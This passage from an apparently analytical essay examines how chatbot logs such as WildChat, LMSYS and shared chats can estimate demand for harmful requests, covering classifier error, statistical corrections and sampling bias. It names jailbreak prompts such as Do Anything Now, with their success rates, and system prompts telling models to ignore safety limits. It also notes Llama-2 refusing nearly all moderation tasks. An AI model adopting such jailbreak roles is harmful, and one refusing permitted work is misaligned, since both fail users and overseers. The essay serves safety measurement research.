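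Counts of open servers are also hard to turn into counts of people. For *Ollama in the Wild*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) scanned the internet for open Ollama servers almost every day for a year. They found 152,137 IP addresses in total but about 13,000 on an average day, and 26.4% of the addresses appeared on only one day. The most common model was a 271-megabyte file, too small to be much help with anything difficult. Many of these servers may be tests or leftovers that nobody uses.

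*Silent Brothers*, a separate scan by SentinelLABS and Censys, found 175,108 Ollama servers over 293 days. At least 201 of them, or about 0.1%, had a standard system prompt that told the model to ignore its safety limits. The true share of servers set up for uncensored use must be higher, because a server with an abliterated model wouldn't need such a prompt and many prompts weren't visible. According to a news report carried by LexisNexis, the researchers could see system prompts for only about a quarter of the models, and judged that 7.5% of those prompts could enable harm. These figures describe what owners set up, not how many people use it, and a server with an uncensored model may have one user, hundreds or none.

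### Consent and the law

Unlike WildChat's users, the people in UpGuard's, Permiso's and AI Dungeon's records never agreed to share their chats, and exposure could do them serious harm. Adam Dodge, who runs an organisation against technology-enabled abuse, told WIRED that leaked confessions would be useful for sexual blackmail. The danger is greatest when a leak connects prompts to names or addresses. Malwarebytes' *AI girlfriend site breached, user fantasies stolen* (2024) describes how reporters tried to contact dozens of people in the data from a 2024 breach of Muah.ai, an uncensored companion app. UpGuard found no usernames in its records, which lowers the risk, but people can also identify themselves in what they write.

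The methods differ in how intrusive they are. Xu and colleagues requested only lists of models and version numbers, and never read or sent a prompt. UpGuard read prompts but sent none. Censys ran its own questions on other people's computers, including a request for the model to reveal its instructions. AetherDevSecOps went furthest by exploiting a flaw to copy private stories in bulk. It then published the findings, partly to pressure the company to fix its security.

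Reading leaked prompts can raise legal problems. Many countries ban unauthorised access to computers, and the lack of a password doesn't automatically make access lawful. Permiso and Elzer's team avoided this problem by recording only what strangers sent to the researchers' own systems. AWS still criticised Permiso, telling Krebs on Security that its researchers had deliberately disregarded good security practice.

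Privacy law applies even when a researcher gained access lawfully. Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), text about an identifiable person is still personal data after it leaks, and information about someone's sex life has extra protection. Oliveira, Sanchez and colleagues (2026) found in *Prompt like a Butterfly, Sting like a Tracker* that some chatbot providers let anyone with a conversation's link read it, including advertising trackers. They assessed such practices under the GDPR and reported them to data protection authorities. They focused mainly on the companies' conduct, but a researcher who copies the same conversations also needs a lawful basis for keeping them.

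A third problem is that the content may be illegal, because some countries ban even fictional sexual text about children. A researcher may not know what a roleplay log contains until they have downloaded it, and a research purpose isn't necessarily a defence.

The best case for using these records is that the exposure has already happened, few other sources exist, and a published total reveals nothing about any one person. That argument supports counting prompts but does little to justify publishing their text. Quoting a few shocking prompts is especially hard to justify, since it exposes their writers without showing how common such prompts are. 404 Media's *Massive AI Chat App Leaked Millions of Users Private Conversations* describes a researcher who copied a million messages from 60,000 users of Chat & Ask AI, an app that connects people to mainstream models. It quotes disturbing questions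 about suicide and making drugs, but these examples can't show how often users asked such questions.

AetherDevSecOps handled publication more carefully than collection. The researcher published only phrases that players had typed in at least ten different stories, with the number of stories for each, and reported deleting the rest. The deletion protects the players, but it also means nobody can check how many innocent stories the word lists caught. Similarly, UpGuard published counts rather than its 952 messages, so other readers can't judge the five scenarios for themselves. Elzer and colleagues were able to release every request their decoys received, with the IP addresses disguised, largely because so few contained anything personal.

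## How flagged messages become a harm rate

Most of the percentages in the last two sections came from the same procedure. Researchers chose a unit to count (turns, conversations or users) and a list of harmful categories, ran a classifier over the text, and set the score above which a message counted as flagged. In the more careful studies, people then read a sample to check how often the classifier was right. Each of these choices can change the result severalfold, even when the users' messages are the same.

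### Turns, conversations and users

Suppose a classifier flags 5% of messages in a log where every conversation has ten messages. The share of conversations with at least one flagged message is 5% if the flagged messages fill entire conversations, and about 40% if they are spread at random.

Flagged messages in WildChat are partly concentrated in the same conversations. Zhao and colleagues ran two classifiers on the logs, and at least one of them flagged 10.46% of user turns and 6.58% of the chatbots' replies. If those flags were scattered at random across WildChat's conversations, roughly 30% of conversations would contain at least one. The actual share was about 19%. Calculating the share of flagged conversations from the share of flagged messages, or the reverse, therefore requires knowing how much the flags cluster.

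Counting replies makes the harm rate depend on the model's behaviour as well as the user's. In April and May 2023, the classifiers flagged a larger share of WildChat's replies than of its user turns. The share of flagged replies then fell sharply, which Zhao and colleagues attribute mainly to an update of OpenAI's models on June 27. If replies count, the share of conversations flagged can therefore fall even if users keep asking for the same things. It can also rise because of refusals, which can themselves trigger a flag, according to OpenAI's developer guide *Moderation*.

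Latent demand is a share of people, so users are the natural unit for measuring it. Counting users instead of appearances can reverse a ranking. Zhao and colleagues counted the best-known jailbreak prompts in WildChat. The most frequent, Narotica, appeared 3,903 times but came from only 211 users, while Do Anything Now appeared 2,337 times and came from 531 users.

The share of users with flagged messages can also mislead, because people who send more messages tend to get more false flags. If a classifier wrongly flags one harmless message in a thousand, someone who sends a thousand harmless messages has a 63% chance of being flagged at least once. Having at least one flagged message is therefore a poor definition of a harmful user, especially in a log where a few people write most of the text.

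### What the categories leave out

The WildChat and LMSYS figures come from a version of OpenAI's classifier that had no category for advice on wrongdoing. In September 2024, after both of the original collections had ended, OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024) announced two "illicit" categories, one for instructions on how to commit wrongdoing and one for wrongdoing that involves violence.

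A polite question about how to launder money could go unflagged, which would make the flagged rate too low as a measure of requests for harmful help. A novelist's sex scene between two adults is flagged, which makes the rate too high. These errors may not cancel, so the true rate of such requests could be higher or lower than the flagged rate.

The new categories help, but they are among the tool's weaker ones. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) gives each category a score for how well the tool catches harmful text without raising false alarms, across all thresholds, where 1 is perfect. The score is 0.950 for sexual text, 0.747 for illicit advice and 0.725 for violent illicit advice. Part of the gap may come from how common each category was in the test data, which affects this kind of score.

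Publishers also remove some categories of conversation before anyone else can count them. According to the *Dataset Card for WildChat-4.8M-Full*, even the full version leaves out every conversation that OpenAI's tool flagged as sexual content involving minors. Removing them cut the total by 1.3%, from 4,804,190 conversations to 4,743,336.

### Where to set the threshold

A classifier usually gives each message a score, and the researcher chooses the cutoff above which a message is flagged. Zhao and colleagues chose a cutoff of 0.1 for Detoxify, whose scores run from 0 to 1, after some initial experiments. A higher cutoff would have lowered Detoxify's flag rate of 8.12%.

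ToxicChat, a hand-labeled collection of prompts from LMSYS, shows how much the choice of threshold can change a harm rate. The researchers' own labels put the true rate of toxic prompts at about 7%. One of the tools they tested was Perspective, Google's service for scoring abusive comments. At the recommended threshold of 0.7, Perspective caught 2.7% of the toxic prompts, which works out to a flagged rate of about 0.2% of all prompts. The researchers also used a threshold of about 0.04 to set aside prompts that were almost certainly harmless. At that threshold, Perspective missed only one of 48 toxic prompts in a trial batch, but 39% of all prompts in the first main batch scored above it.

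Even with a better classifier, someone has to choose what counts as harmful, because people disagree about where harm begins. Qwen (2025), the team behind Alibaba's language models, built a classifier called Qwen3Guard with a middle label, "controversial", between safe and unsafe. It was measured by F1, a score out of 100 that penalises both missed harms and false alarms. On the ToxicChat benchmark, the largest version scored 82.8 when controversial prompts counted as safe and 68.9 when they counted as unsafe. On another benchmark, Aegis, the order reversed, with 76.0 when they counted as safe and 91.4 when they counted as unsafe. The people who labelled the two benchmarks evidently drew the line in different places. Adjusting the classifier's threshold doesn't fully solve this. *FlexGuard* (2026) found that existing moderation models got substantially worse when the required strictness changed,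 even with thresholds tuned for each level.

### Two classifiers on the same log

WildChat is unusually informative about classifier error because two tools went over the same turns. Their overlap fills in a table:

| Share of user turns | OpenAI flagged | OpenAI did not flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detoxify flagged | 3.73% | 4.39% | 8.12% |
| Detoxify did not flag | 2.32% | 89.56% | 91.88% |
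| Total | 6.05% | 93.95% | 100% |

The tools agree on 93.29% of turns: both flag 3.73%, and neither flags 89.56%. Because most turns get no flag, two tools that flagged turns at random at these same rates would be expected to agree on (0.0812 × 0.0605) + (0.9188 × 0.9395), or 86.81%, of turns.

Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement the tools actually fill:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.9329 − 0.8681) / (1 − 0.8681) ≈ 0.49

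A kappa of 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 would mean no more than chance, so these tools get about halfway.

Kappa doesn't show which tool is wrong when the two disagree. Zhao and colleagues checked by hand some of the turns that only one tool had flagged, and found that most were toxic. The tools therefore disagreed largely because each missed toxic turns that the other caught, so both headline rates are probably too low.

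How low? Ecologists face a similar problem when they count fish in a lake. They catch some, mark them, release them, and later see what share of a second catch carries marks. Here Detoxify's flags are the first catch. OpenAI's tool also flagged 3.73 of Detoxify's 8.12 percentage points, or 46%. If it catches 46% of toxic turns in general, then its own 6.05% represents 46% of the total:

total toxic turns ≈ (8.12% × 6.05%) / 3.73% ≈ 13.2%

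About 2.7% of user turns would then be toxic text that neither tool flagged.

One of the two strong assumptions behind this capture-recapture estimate is that the tools catch toxic turns independently of each other. That is doubtful, because both tools catch blunt obscenity more easily than veiled threats. This shared pattern inflates the overlap between the turns they flag, which makes the 13.2% estimate too low.

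The other assumption is that neither tool raises false alarms. If they do, the error runs the opposite way and the estimate is too high. Even if "most" of the flags raised by only one tool were correct, 30% of them could be wrong. In that case, and if every flag the tools shared was right, the estimate falls to about 9.8%. The 13% figure suggests that both tools missed plenty of toxic text, but it depends far too heavily on these assumptions to replace the published rates.

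### What ToxicChat changed

Capture-recapture infers what classifiers miss. LMSYS could measure it, because four researchers had labeled ToxicChat's prompts. The results were poor for tools built on older data, mostly comments from social media:

| Classifier | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 84.3% | 11.7% |
| Perspective | 90.9% | 2.7% |
| ToxDectRoberta | 75.9% | 22.4% |
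| HateBERT | 6.3% | 77.3% |
| Small model trained on six older datasets | 50.2% | 37.2% |
| The same small model trained on ToxicChat | 75.9% | 68.7% |

Precision is the share of flags that are correct, and recall is the share of toxic prompts that the tool flags. HateBERT's precision was no better than that of flagging prompts at random. Most of the prompts OpenAI's tool flagged were toxic, but it missed nearly nine in ten toxic prompts.

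Dividing recall by precision gives the ratio of the flagged rate to the true rate. For OpenAI's tool the ratio is 0.14, so it would flag about a seventh as many of these prompts as are actually toxic. For the model trained on ToxicChat the ratio is 0.91. That model still missed almost a third of toxic prompts, and a quarter of its flags were wrong, but the two kinds of error nearly cancelled out. A classifier can therefore be unreliable about single messages and still give a reasonable estimate of the overall rate, as long as somebody has checked it on the same kind of text.

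Newer classifiers aren't always better. In Qwen's figures, Meta's Llama Guard 4 has an F1 of 51.3 on ToxicChat, below both its predecessor's 53.8 and the 72.1 that the small model trained on ToxicChat reached in 2023. Qwen3Guard does better, but its score of 82.8 depends on choosing the looser setting.

ToxicChat covers only opening messages from two weeks in the spring of 2023, nearly all in English. In a trial on 720 prompts, the researchers' labels agreed 96.11% of the time. If that is an average over pairs of researchers, it corresponds to a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of about 0.71, which is good but still allows for disagreement on many of the toxic prompts.

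### Language models as judges

Researchers increasingly use a general language model to label each message according to a written policy. This should suit request logs better, since a policy can describe any category of harm.

In an early test of language models as moderators, Zheng and colleagues assembled a deliberately hard set of 110 messages from LMSYS-Chat-1M, most of them harmful ones that OpenAI's moderation tool had missed. GPT-4 had an F1 of 0.71 (out of 1), and an updated version of OpenAI's tool had 0.36. Llama-2-7B-chat scored 0.00 because it refused nearly all of the moderation tasks.

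Later models match human labels much more closely. On a sample of 5,000 ToxicChat prompts, Zhang, Peng and Loftin (2026), in *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation*, measured recall of 92% for GPT-5.2 and 99% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. They also split "unsafe" into three questions: whether the wording is offensive, whether the author shows harmful intent, and whether the text contains usable instructions. On ToxicChat prompts where the correct answers about intent and instructions differed, the four models tested got both right only 6% to 17% of the time. For example, Llama-3.1-70B marked "how do I kill a person and get away with it?" unsafe on both counts, although the prompt suggests intent but contains no instructions.

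The reference answers in that study came from GPT-4.1's ratings and a set of fixed rules. On a sample of 200 texts, the majority view of five human readers matched these answers 82% to 98% of the time, depending on the question. The readers agreed with one another on intent only 71% of the time, so part of the difficulty is the question itself. The question about instructions covers only text that contains a method, so a neutral request for a dangerous method could go unflagged by all three tests. These requests matter most for estimating demand for harmful help.

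Agreement figures for judges need the same correction for chance as the WildChat figures. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026), two judges from different companies assessed whether a model had given unsafe help in each of 250 replies. They agreed on 95.2% of the replies, with a kappa of 0.67. In *MHSafeEval* (2026), a test of chatbots acting as counsellors, a judge agreed with experts on 77.9% to 86.8% of replies, but kappa was only 0.33 to 0.39.

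Kappa also depends on how common harm is in the sample. *Chain of Risk* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.71 to 0.74 between judges and people on a balanced sample of 80 examples. A judge that correctly classifies 87% of harmful text and 87% of harmless text has a kappa of 0.74 when half the sample is harmful, but 0.35 in a log where 5% of the text is harmful. All three of these tests also used models' outputs, and a short user message often gives a judge less information.

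Judges are least accurate when they have to apply many policies at once. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* counts a model as accurate only if it gets every policy right for a text. By that strict standard, GPT-5 Thinking scored 43.2% and OpenAI's internal moderation model scored 52.2%. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that judges disagree more about some kinds of harm than others, so a single error rate for a whole log can be wrong for every category in it.

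### Correcting the rate

If the error rates are known, the correction is simple. Epidemiologists have used it since Rogan and Gladen's *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), which showed that the share of people who test positive is a bad estimate of how many have a disease. The formula needs two numbers. Sensitivity is another name for recall, and specificity is the share of harmless items that the classifier correctly leaves alone. The flagged rate combines correct flags and false alarms:

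flagged rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that when rates from language-model judges are not corrected for the judge's errors, they are too high when the true rate is low and too low when it is high. A classifier with 90% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity would overstate true rates below about 1% and understate those above it. It would therefore understate a common category such as sexual text and overstate a rare one such as requests for help with weapons.

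Sensitivity and specificity are hard to estimate well. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) applies the correction to an HIV survey in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants, or 5.3%, tested positive. The corrected rate is 2.4%, but its standard error is 3.7 percentage points, mainly because specificity was estimated from only 32 people without HIV. The true rate could be anywhere from close to zero to nearly 10%.

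Error rates also have to come from similar text. On ToxicChat, OpenAI's tool had a sensitivity of 11.7% and a specificity of about 99.8%, calculated from its precision. Correcting WildChat's 6.05% with those rates would imply that 51% of what visitors typed was toxic, which is hard to believe. The estimate is probably too high because WildChat's flagged text is mostly sexual, and the tool catches sexual text far more reliably than the mixture in ToxicChat. With 46% sensitivity and no false alarms, the formula gives 13%, which is the capture-recapture estimate again.

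The denominator, sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0 for one that does no better than chance. The smaller it is, the more the division magnifies errors. For OpenAI's tool on ToxicChat it is 0.115, so an error in the flagged rate grows almost ninefold. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found values from 0.09 to 0.67 when language models marked exam answers. In one comparison of two models, using the same error rates for both made the better model look worse, with apparently high confidence. Comparing flagged rates between models in LMSYS-Chat-1M carries a similar risk, because the tool may catch more of the harmful text that users send to one model than to another.

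### When the danger is rare

Suppose that one conversation in 100,000 is dangerous, and that a classifier has 90% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity. In a log of a million conversations, about the size of WildChat, the classifier would catch nine of the ten dangerous ones. It would also wrongly flag 0.1% of the rest, or about 1,000 conversations. Fewer than one flag in a hundred would be correct, and the flagged rate of about 0.1% would be roughly a hundred times the true rate.

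A specificity of 99.9% is also generous. *TRACE* (2026) tested 18 moderation models. PolyGuard-8B, one of the better balanced, missed 9.58% of unsafe prompts and flagged 9.11% of safe ones. At that false-positive rate, the million conversations would produce 91,000 false alarms, although ordinary chat is probably easier to classify than a benchmark's prompts.

The correction formula is little help here. If the true specificity is 99.9% but a researcher believes it is 99.91%, the corrected rate is 12 in 100,000 instead of 1 in 100,000. Even if the researcher knew the specificity exactly, chance alone would make the number of false alarms vary by about 32 either way from one log to the next. That is more than enough to hide nine real cases, so a log with ten dangerous conversations would look the same as a log with none.

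Using the classifier as a filter works if people read everything it flags. Suppose it flags 1,000 of a million conversations and catches nine of the ten dangerous ones. Researchers can read the flagged conversations in a few days and count the actual cases. That count is a minimum, provided that the readers can recognise a dangerous request. The tenth dangerous conversation is among the 999,000 unflagged ones, and reading a sample of those would almost certainly not find it. To learn how much the filter misses, researchers have to write their own dangerous requests, in the polite wording that real users might choose, and see how many get through.

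## Who is in the logs and whom they stand for

Even after correcting every classifier error, researchers cannot infer latent demand from a flagged rate alone, because the rate counts messages rather than people. They also need to know how many visitors wrote the flagged messages and whom those visitors resemble, since the visitors to WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M are not a random sample of any population.

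### From flagged turns to users

WildChat has about 2.64 million user turns from 204,736 IP addresses, and OpenAI's tool flagged 6.05% of the turns, or about 160,000. If each flagged turn came from a different address, 78% of the addresses would have sent one. If the senders averaged a hundred flagged turns each, they would make up 0.8% of the addresses. The turn rate is the same in both cases, so one can infer almost nothing from it about the share of users who sent flagged turns.

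Jailbreak prompts give a partial view of the real distribution, because Zhao and colleagues counted both the uses and the users of the seven best-known ones:

| Prompt | Uses | Users (IP addresses) | Uses per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narotica | 3,903 | 211 | 18.5 |
| Do Anything Now | 2,337 | 531 | 4.4 |
| NsfwGPT | 1,684 | 294 | 5.7 |
| EroticaChan | 883 | 88 | 10.0 |
| 4chan user | 408 | 56 | 7.3 |
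| Alphabreak | 356 | 72 | 4.9 |
| JailMommy | 274 | 45 | 6.1 |

The user counts add up to 1,297, but anyone who tried several prompts appears in several rows. The true number could be as low as 531, if everyone who used one of the other prompts also used Do Anything Now. So between 0.26% and 0.63% of WildChat's addresses used at least one of the seven prompts. The share that tried any jailbreak must be higher, since people also write their own prompts or copy less famous ones.

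Zhao and colleagues also report how often each prompt worked, counting a success when either classifier flagged the chatbot's reply. By that test, NsfwGPT worked 68% of the time and Do Anything Now only 16%. Part of this gap probably comes from the test, because the classifiers are good at spotting erotica and several of the prompts, judging by their names, were meant to produce it. Someone using Do Anything Now to get calm, polite instructions for a crime could have succeeded without setting off either classifier.

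No one seems to have published the share of WildChat's users who sent at least one flagged message. Somebody could calculate it from the full release, which includes both moderation labels and disguised IP addresses. A single flagged message may be a false alarm or a joke, so it would also help to know how many addresses sent flagged messages on several days, and what share of all flagged messages came from the busiest 1% of addresses.

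The share of users who sent flagged text could be far below 6%. According to *AI Fiction in the Wild*, counting only one conversation per user cuts fiction's share of English WildChat conversations from 34% to 7.1%. Flagged text in WildChat is mostly sexual, and much of it is fiction, so it may also come largely from a few heavy users. But the share of users could exceed the share of turns if many people tried one explicit prompt and never came back.

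Heavy users also tend to repeat themselves. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno, 2026) started from 211,414 WildChat conversations that opened with a request for the chatbot to do a task, and analysed the 139,535 from users with more than three conversations. Just 2,032 users, each with at least ten conversations spread over at least 15 days, accounted for 28% of the original set. How they phrased requests settled within a handful of conversations, and wording from a user's earliest chats was 5 to 50 times more likely to recur. We therefore learn much less about demand from a heavy user's hundredth message than from a new user's first.

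### IP addresses and people

All of these user counts treat each IP address as one person. But one person may use several addresses, at home, at work and on a phone, and hundreds of people at a university or on a mobile network may share one.

When one person uses several addresses, harmful users usually look rarer than they are. Someone who uses four addresses and sends one flagged message counts as one flagged user and three unflagged ones. Shared addresses make harmful users look more common. If 2% of people send something flagged and 20 people share each address, about a third of the addresses will have a flagged message.

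Researchers have tried to correct for both overcounting and undercounting. The fiction study merged addresses from the same state if they had sent very similar prompts, which reduced 12,947 addresses to 10,082 estimated users. This method can count strangers as one user when they paste in the same popular template. That is a particular problem for counting harmful users, because jailbreak prompts are the sort of text that strangers copy and share.

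Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) were more worried about shared networks. In the standard version of WildChat-4.8M, they dropped every address linked to more than three countries, states or languages, or to more than 161 conversations. The 3,099 addresses they removed were only 0.17% of all addresses but accounted for 677,000 conversations, or 21% of the total. Some were surely shared networks or programs, but the filter may also have removed single people who used the site constantly.

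The number of addresses in the later release may also overstate the number of users. After the filter, 1.83 million addresses remained, averaging 1.4 conversations each, compared with about five in the original WildChat. The number of addresses jumped at the same times as the automated traffic, and the share of conversations from returning addresses fell. Programs that switch between addresses would explain this pattern. If they are the cause, dividing the number of harmful users by 1.83 million would make harmful users look rarer than they are, because the programs inflated the total.

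### WildChat compared with Bing Copilot

Hicke and Tomlinson compared WildChat with records from Microsoft's Bing Copilot, a mainstream chatbot. Most outside researchers don't have access to such records. Bing Copilot identifies users by account logins and cookies, which track people much more reliably than IP addresses do.

Their main sample contained 11,905 people who used Copilot in English between April and September 2024. To find newcomers, they left out anyone who had used it in the previous three months. They drew about 250 people for each number of active days from 1 to 49, and another 250 with 50 or more. A simple random sample would have contained very few heavy users, because most people used Copilot on only a few days. A language model labelled each conversation by subject and by purpose, such as looking up a fact or generating text.

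The two groups of users wanted different things, even when the comparison covers only people active on ten days or fewer:

| Subject | Bing Copilot | WildChat-4.8M |
|---|---|---|
| Creative writing and editing | 3.5% | 21.6% |
| Programming | 5.1% | 14.5% |
| Computers and electronics | 9.5% | 2.9% |
| Home and car | 4.9% | 1.2% |
| Travel | 3.2% | 0.6% |
| Shopping | 1.7% | 0.6% |

WildChat's users were most like Copilot's heaviest users, those active on 26 days or more. Hicke and Tomlinson measured this with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. When they compared the purposes of conversations, WildChat's divergence was 0.34 from Copilot's light users and 0.26 from its heavy users. For subjects, it was 0.28 and 0.19. Heavy use explains only part of the difference between WildChat and Copilot, though, because creative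 writing made up about 6% of heavy Copilot users' conversations, far below its share among WildChat's light users.

The Copilot records are evidence against treating WildChat as a preview of what ordinary people will ask once they have had more practice. People who became heavy Copilot users already behaved differently from other users in their first conversations, and individuals changed little over the following months. Most of the change in Copilot's overall traffic came from new people arriving with different habits.

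The study didn't measure harm, but it suggests that WildChat's flagged rate is likely too high. Creative writing is about six times as common among WildChat's light users as among Copilot's. If all of WildChat's flagged turns came from creative writing, and Copilot's creative writers produced flagged text as often as WildChat's, then the 6.05% rate on WildChat would correspond to about 1% on Copilot. Both assumptions are crude, and the flagged rate and the creative-writing share come from different releases of WildChat, so the 1% only illustrates how much a rate can depend on the mix of users.

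Copilot isn't a neutral baseline either. It was attached to a search engine, and about 50 to 60% of its users' tasks were simple factual look-ups. People who wanted erotica had little reason to try it. People who used ChatGPT every day for work might fall between the two groups.

Harmless automated traffic has the opposite effect, lowering the flagged rate without any change in what people want. The ten most common templates that Hicke and Tomlinson found account for more than 15% of the standard release and include ones for checking job adverts, translating recipes and labelling terms in financial text.

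### OpenAI's test of WildChat

Other evidence seems to favour WildChat. OpenAI's researchers have used it to predict fairly accurately how often new models would misbehave in ChatGPT.

In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) deleted the final reply from each of about 100,000 random WildChat conversations and had five recent OpenAI models write new ones. Another model checked the new replies for 19 kinds of failure, including hateful text, help with violent crime and invented facts. Sheahan and Carroll then compared the failure rates with those in real ChatGPT conversations, which were checked the same way. Although the prompts were two to three years old, the WildChat predictions were on average within roughly a factor of three of the real rates, and 95% were within a factor of eleven.

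In six categories connected with agentic work, where a model uses tools and carries out a task over many steps, the prediction errors were about 37 times as large as in the other categories. A few very large errors probably account for most of that ratio, because the average error across all the misalignment categories was only 3.6-fold. Most WildChat conversations are brief, and in 3% of those sampled the user had only said hello.

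*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) gives a fuller account, covering three of the five models. The average error was 2.44-fold with WildChat prompts and 1.75-fold with recent ChatGPT prompts. WildChat prompts correctly predicted which of two models would fail more often in a given category 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

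These results concern how models behave, and a model's failure rate reveals little about what users want. For harmful requests, the two are related by

rate of harmful replies = rate of harmful requests × share that the model complies with

GPT-5.4, for example, helped with non-violent wrongdoing in 11.4 of every 100,000 replies. If it complied with one such request in ten, users were making 114 requests per 100,000 messages, or 1,140 if it complied with one in a hundred. Hateful replies rose from 17.8 per 100,000 with GPT-5.2 to 39.0 with GPT-5.4. Part of that rise probably came from the new model rather than from a change in what users asked for, because the rate was already 25.1 when Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 prompts from the GPT-5.2 period.

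The test provides some indirect evidence about users. If WildChat's visitors asked for hateful text a hundred times as often as ChatGPT's users, the predictions for hateful replies should have been far too high. Differences that large are therefore unlikely in categories where the predictions were close. Smaller differences could easily go unnoticed, particularly since old jailbreak prompts may no longer work on new models, which would offset some of the overprediction.

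The ChatGPT data also leaves out many of the people who matter most for latent demand. Williams and colleagues excluded Temporary Chats, which aren't kept in a user's history, and users who had opted out of letting OpenAI train on their chats. They also excluded business customers and conversations with attached files. Someone with a question to hide has a good reason to use a Temporary Chat or opt out of training. So even if WildChat matches the remaining traffic, it may be a poor guide to what those people ask.

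### Anonymity, recruitment and recording

WildChat's flagged rate is probably too high for ordinary chatbot users and too low for people who seek out an uncensored model. As a measure of the latent demand for harmful help among WildChat's own visitors, some biases make it too high and others make it too low.

Zhao and colleagues warn that a site without registration may attract people who want conversations they would avoid elsewhere, which makes the log less representative of the public. But anonymity also lets any given visitor ask more freely, which brings the log closer to latent demand. Researchers would have to follow the same people on an anonymous service and a registered one to separate these two effects.

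People shared links to WildChat's chatbots on various Reddit forums, so members of those forums are probably overrepresented. This could raise or lower the flagged rate, depending on the forums, which the WildChat paper doesn't name. A link in a group for programmers would bring in coding questions and lower the rate, while one in a group for AI erotica would raise it. Zhao and colleagues expected many visitors from the IT community because Hugging Face hosted the site. But in a sample of English conversations, only 6.7% opened with a coding request, while 61.9% opened with a request for help with writing or similar tasks.

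*AI Fiction in the Wild* suggests that free access may also have attracted people who had low incomes, lived in countries where ChatGPT was banned, or wanted to push the model towards prohibited content. About 30% of WildChat's users were in Russia, China or Hong Kong, where OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT. Many of them presumably wanted an ordinary chatbot. Their messages would make flagged messages from people testing the model's limits a smaller share of the log.

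WildChat's visitors agreed to publication before they typed anything, which should lower the rate of harmful requests. The size of this effect is unknown, but it probably varies by type of request. Someone writing erotica anonymously loses little if a stranger reads it, whereas someone planning a crime could go to prison. If so, the log undercounts the most serious requests more than sexual ones, and the high rate of sexual text doesn't show that people asked freely about everything.

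### Chats that people choose to share

Conversations that people publish afterwards avoid the problem of users knowing they are being recorded, and tend to have low flagged rates. ShareChat's rate for user turns was less than half WildChat's. Yan and colleagues found a rate of 2.8% for ShareChat's ChatGPT conversations alone, so its wider range of chatbots doesn't explain the gap.

The lowest figure comes from Knostic, a company that sells AI security products. For *An Analysis of the Uses and Risks of Large Language Models (LLMs)*, its researcher Aharon (2025) collected 13,455 conversations from sites where people post their chats. Software that used keywords and context found sensitive or rule-breaking content in about 126 of them (0.94%). Many of those were harmless. Most of the 49 that involved violence were about history or science, and many of the 32 about illegal activity were theoretical,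 such as a question about which countries allow certain drugs.

Aharon also used more than 15 text patterns to search for jailbreaks and found one, in which the user asked the model to play a dead grandmother who explained how to make an explosive. In *sharetrawl*, language models labelled 1,173 of 243,997 shared conversations as jailbreaks, about 65 times Aharon's rate. The collections cover different periods and services, and a short list of patterns would also miss most jailbreaks that didn't follow a well-known script.

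Aharon attributes the low rates to effective safeguards and to people's wish to look good in public. Both explanations are plausible, but we can't test either with a collection of published chats, because it contains none of the chats that people kept to themselves. Aharon concedes this and suggests that the worst conversations probably stay private.

A short calculation shows how much depends on people's choices about sharing. Let p be the flagged share of all conversations, q the flagged share of published ones, and k the chance that someone publishes a flagged conversation divided by the chance that they publish a harmless one. Then

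q / (1 − q) = k × p / (1 − p)

If people are a tenth as likely to publish a flagged conversation as a harmless one, Aharon's 0.94% implies that 8.7% of all conversations would be flagged. If they are twice as likely to publish it, perhaps because it is funny or shocking, the figure is 0.47%. Nobody has measured this relative likelihood, k, and it probably differs between a rude joke and a request for help with a crime.

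Sharing also changes the kind of harm in the log. In *sharetrawl*, 84% of the flagged conversations involved misinformation and only 13% were sexual, while nearly nine tenths of WildChat's flagged turns were sexual. The models that labelled *sharetrawl* also judged the chatbot's side of the conversation, so a false answer to an innocent question could count as misinformation. The overall rates are similar only by coincidence, with 6.15% of conversations flagged in *sharetrawl* and 6.05% of user turns in WildChat.

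Rates varied by service, from 2.28% for Perplexity to 10.37% for Grok, with ChatGPT at 4.13%. A single combined rate for "AI users" would mostly reflect how many links the collectors had found for each service. Grok made up a third of the conversations in *sharetrawl* but only a tenth of those in ShareChat.

### Refusals and users who leave

Refusals can reduce the number of people who make harmful requests while increasing the number of harmful requests. Suppose a site has 1,000 users a month, of whom 50 want something harmful and the other 950 each send ten harmless messages. If the model never refuses, the 50 send four harmful messages each, and 2.1% of all messages are harmful. If the model does refuse, 30 of the 50 give up after one attempt and the other 20 each send a dozen reworded versions, which raises the harmful share of messages to 2.8%. The next month, those 30 are gone, and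 the share of users making harmful requests has fallen from 5% to 2.1%. If the remaining 20 continue as before, 2.5% of messages are harmful, which is still more than on the model that never refuses.

The numbers are invented, but they show why the share of messages that are flagged isn't enough to determine whether refusals work. It also matters whether the people who stop asking have lost interest or found another tool.

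WildChat's monthly figures offer a little evidence on this. At first, a larger share of replies than of users' messages was flagged. After OpenAI's model update of June 27, 2023, the flagged share of replies fell below that of users' messages and kept declining. The share of users' messages must therefore have fallen less, if it fell at all. Many people evidently kept sending explicit or abusive text after the models had become less likely to reply in kind.

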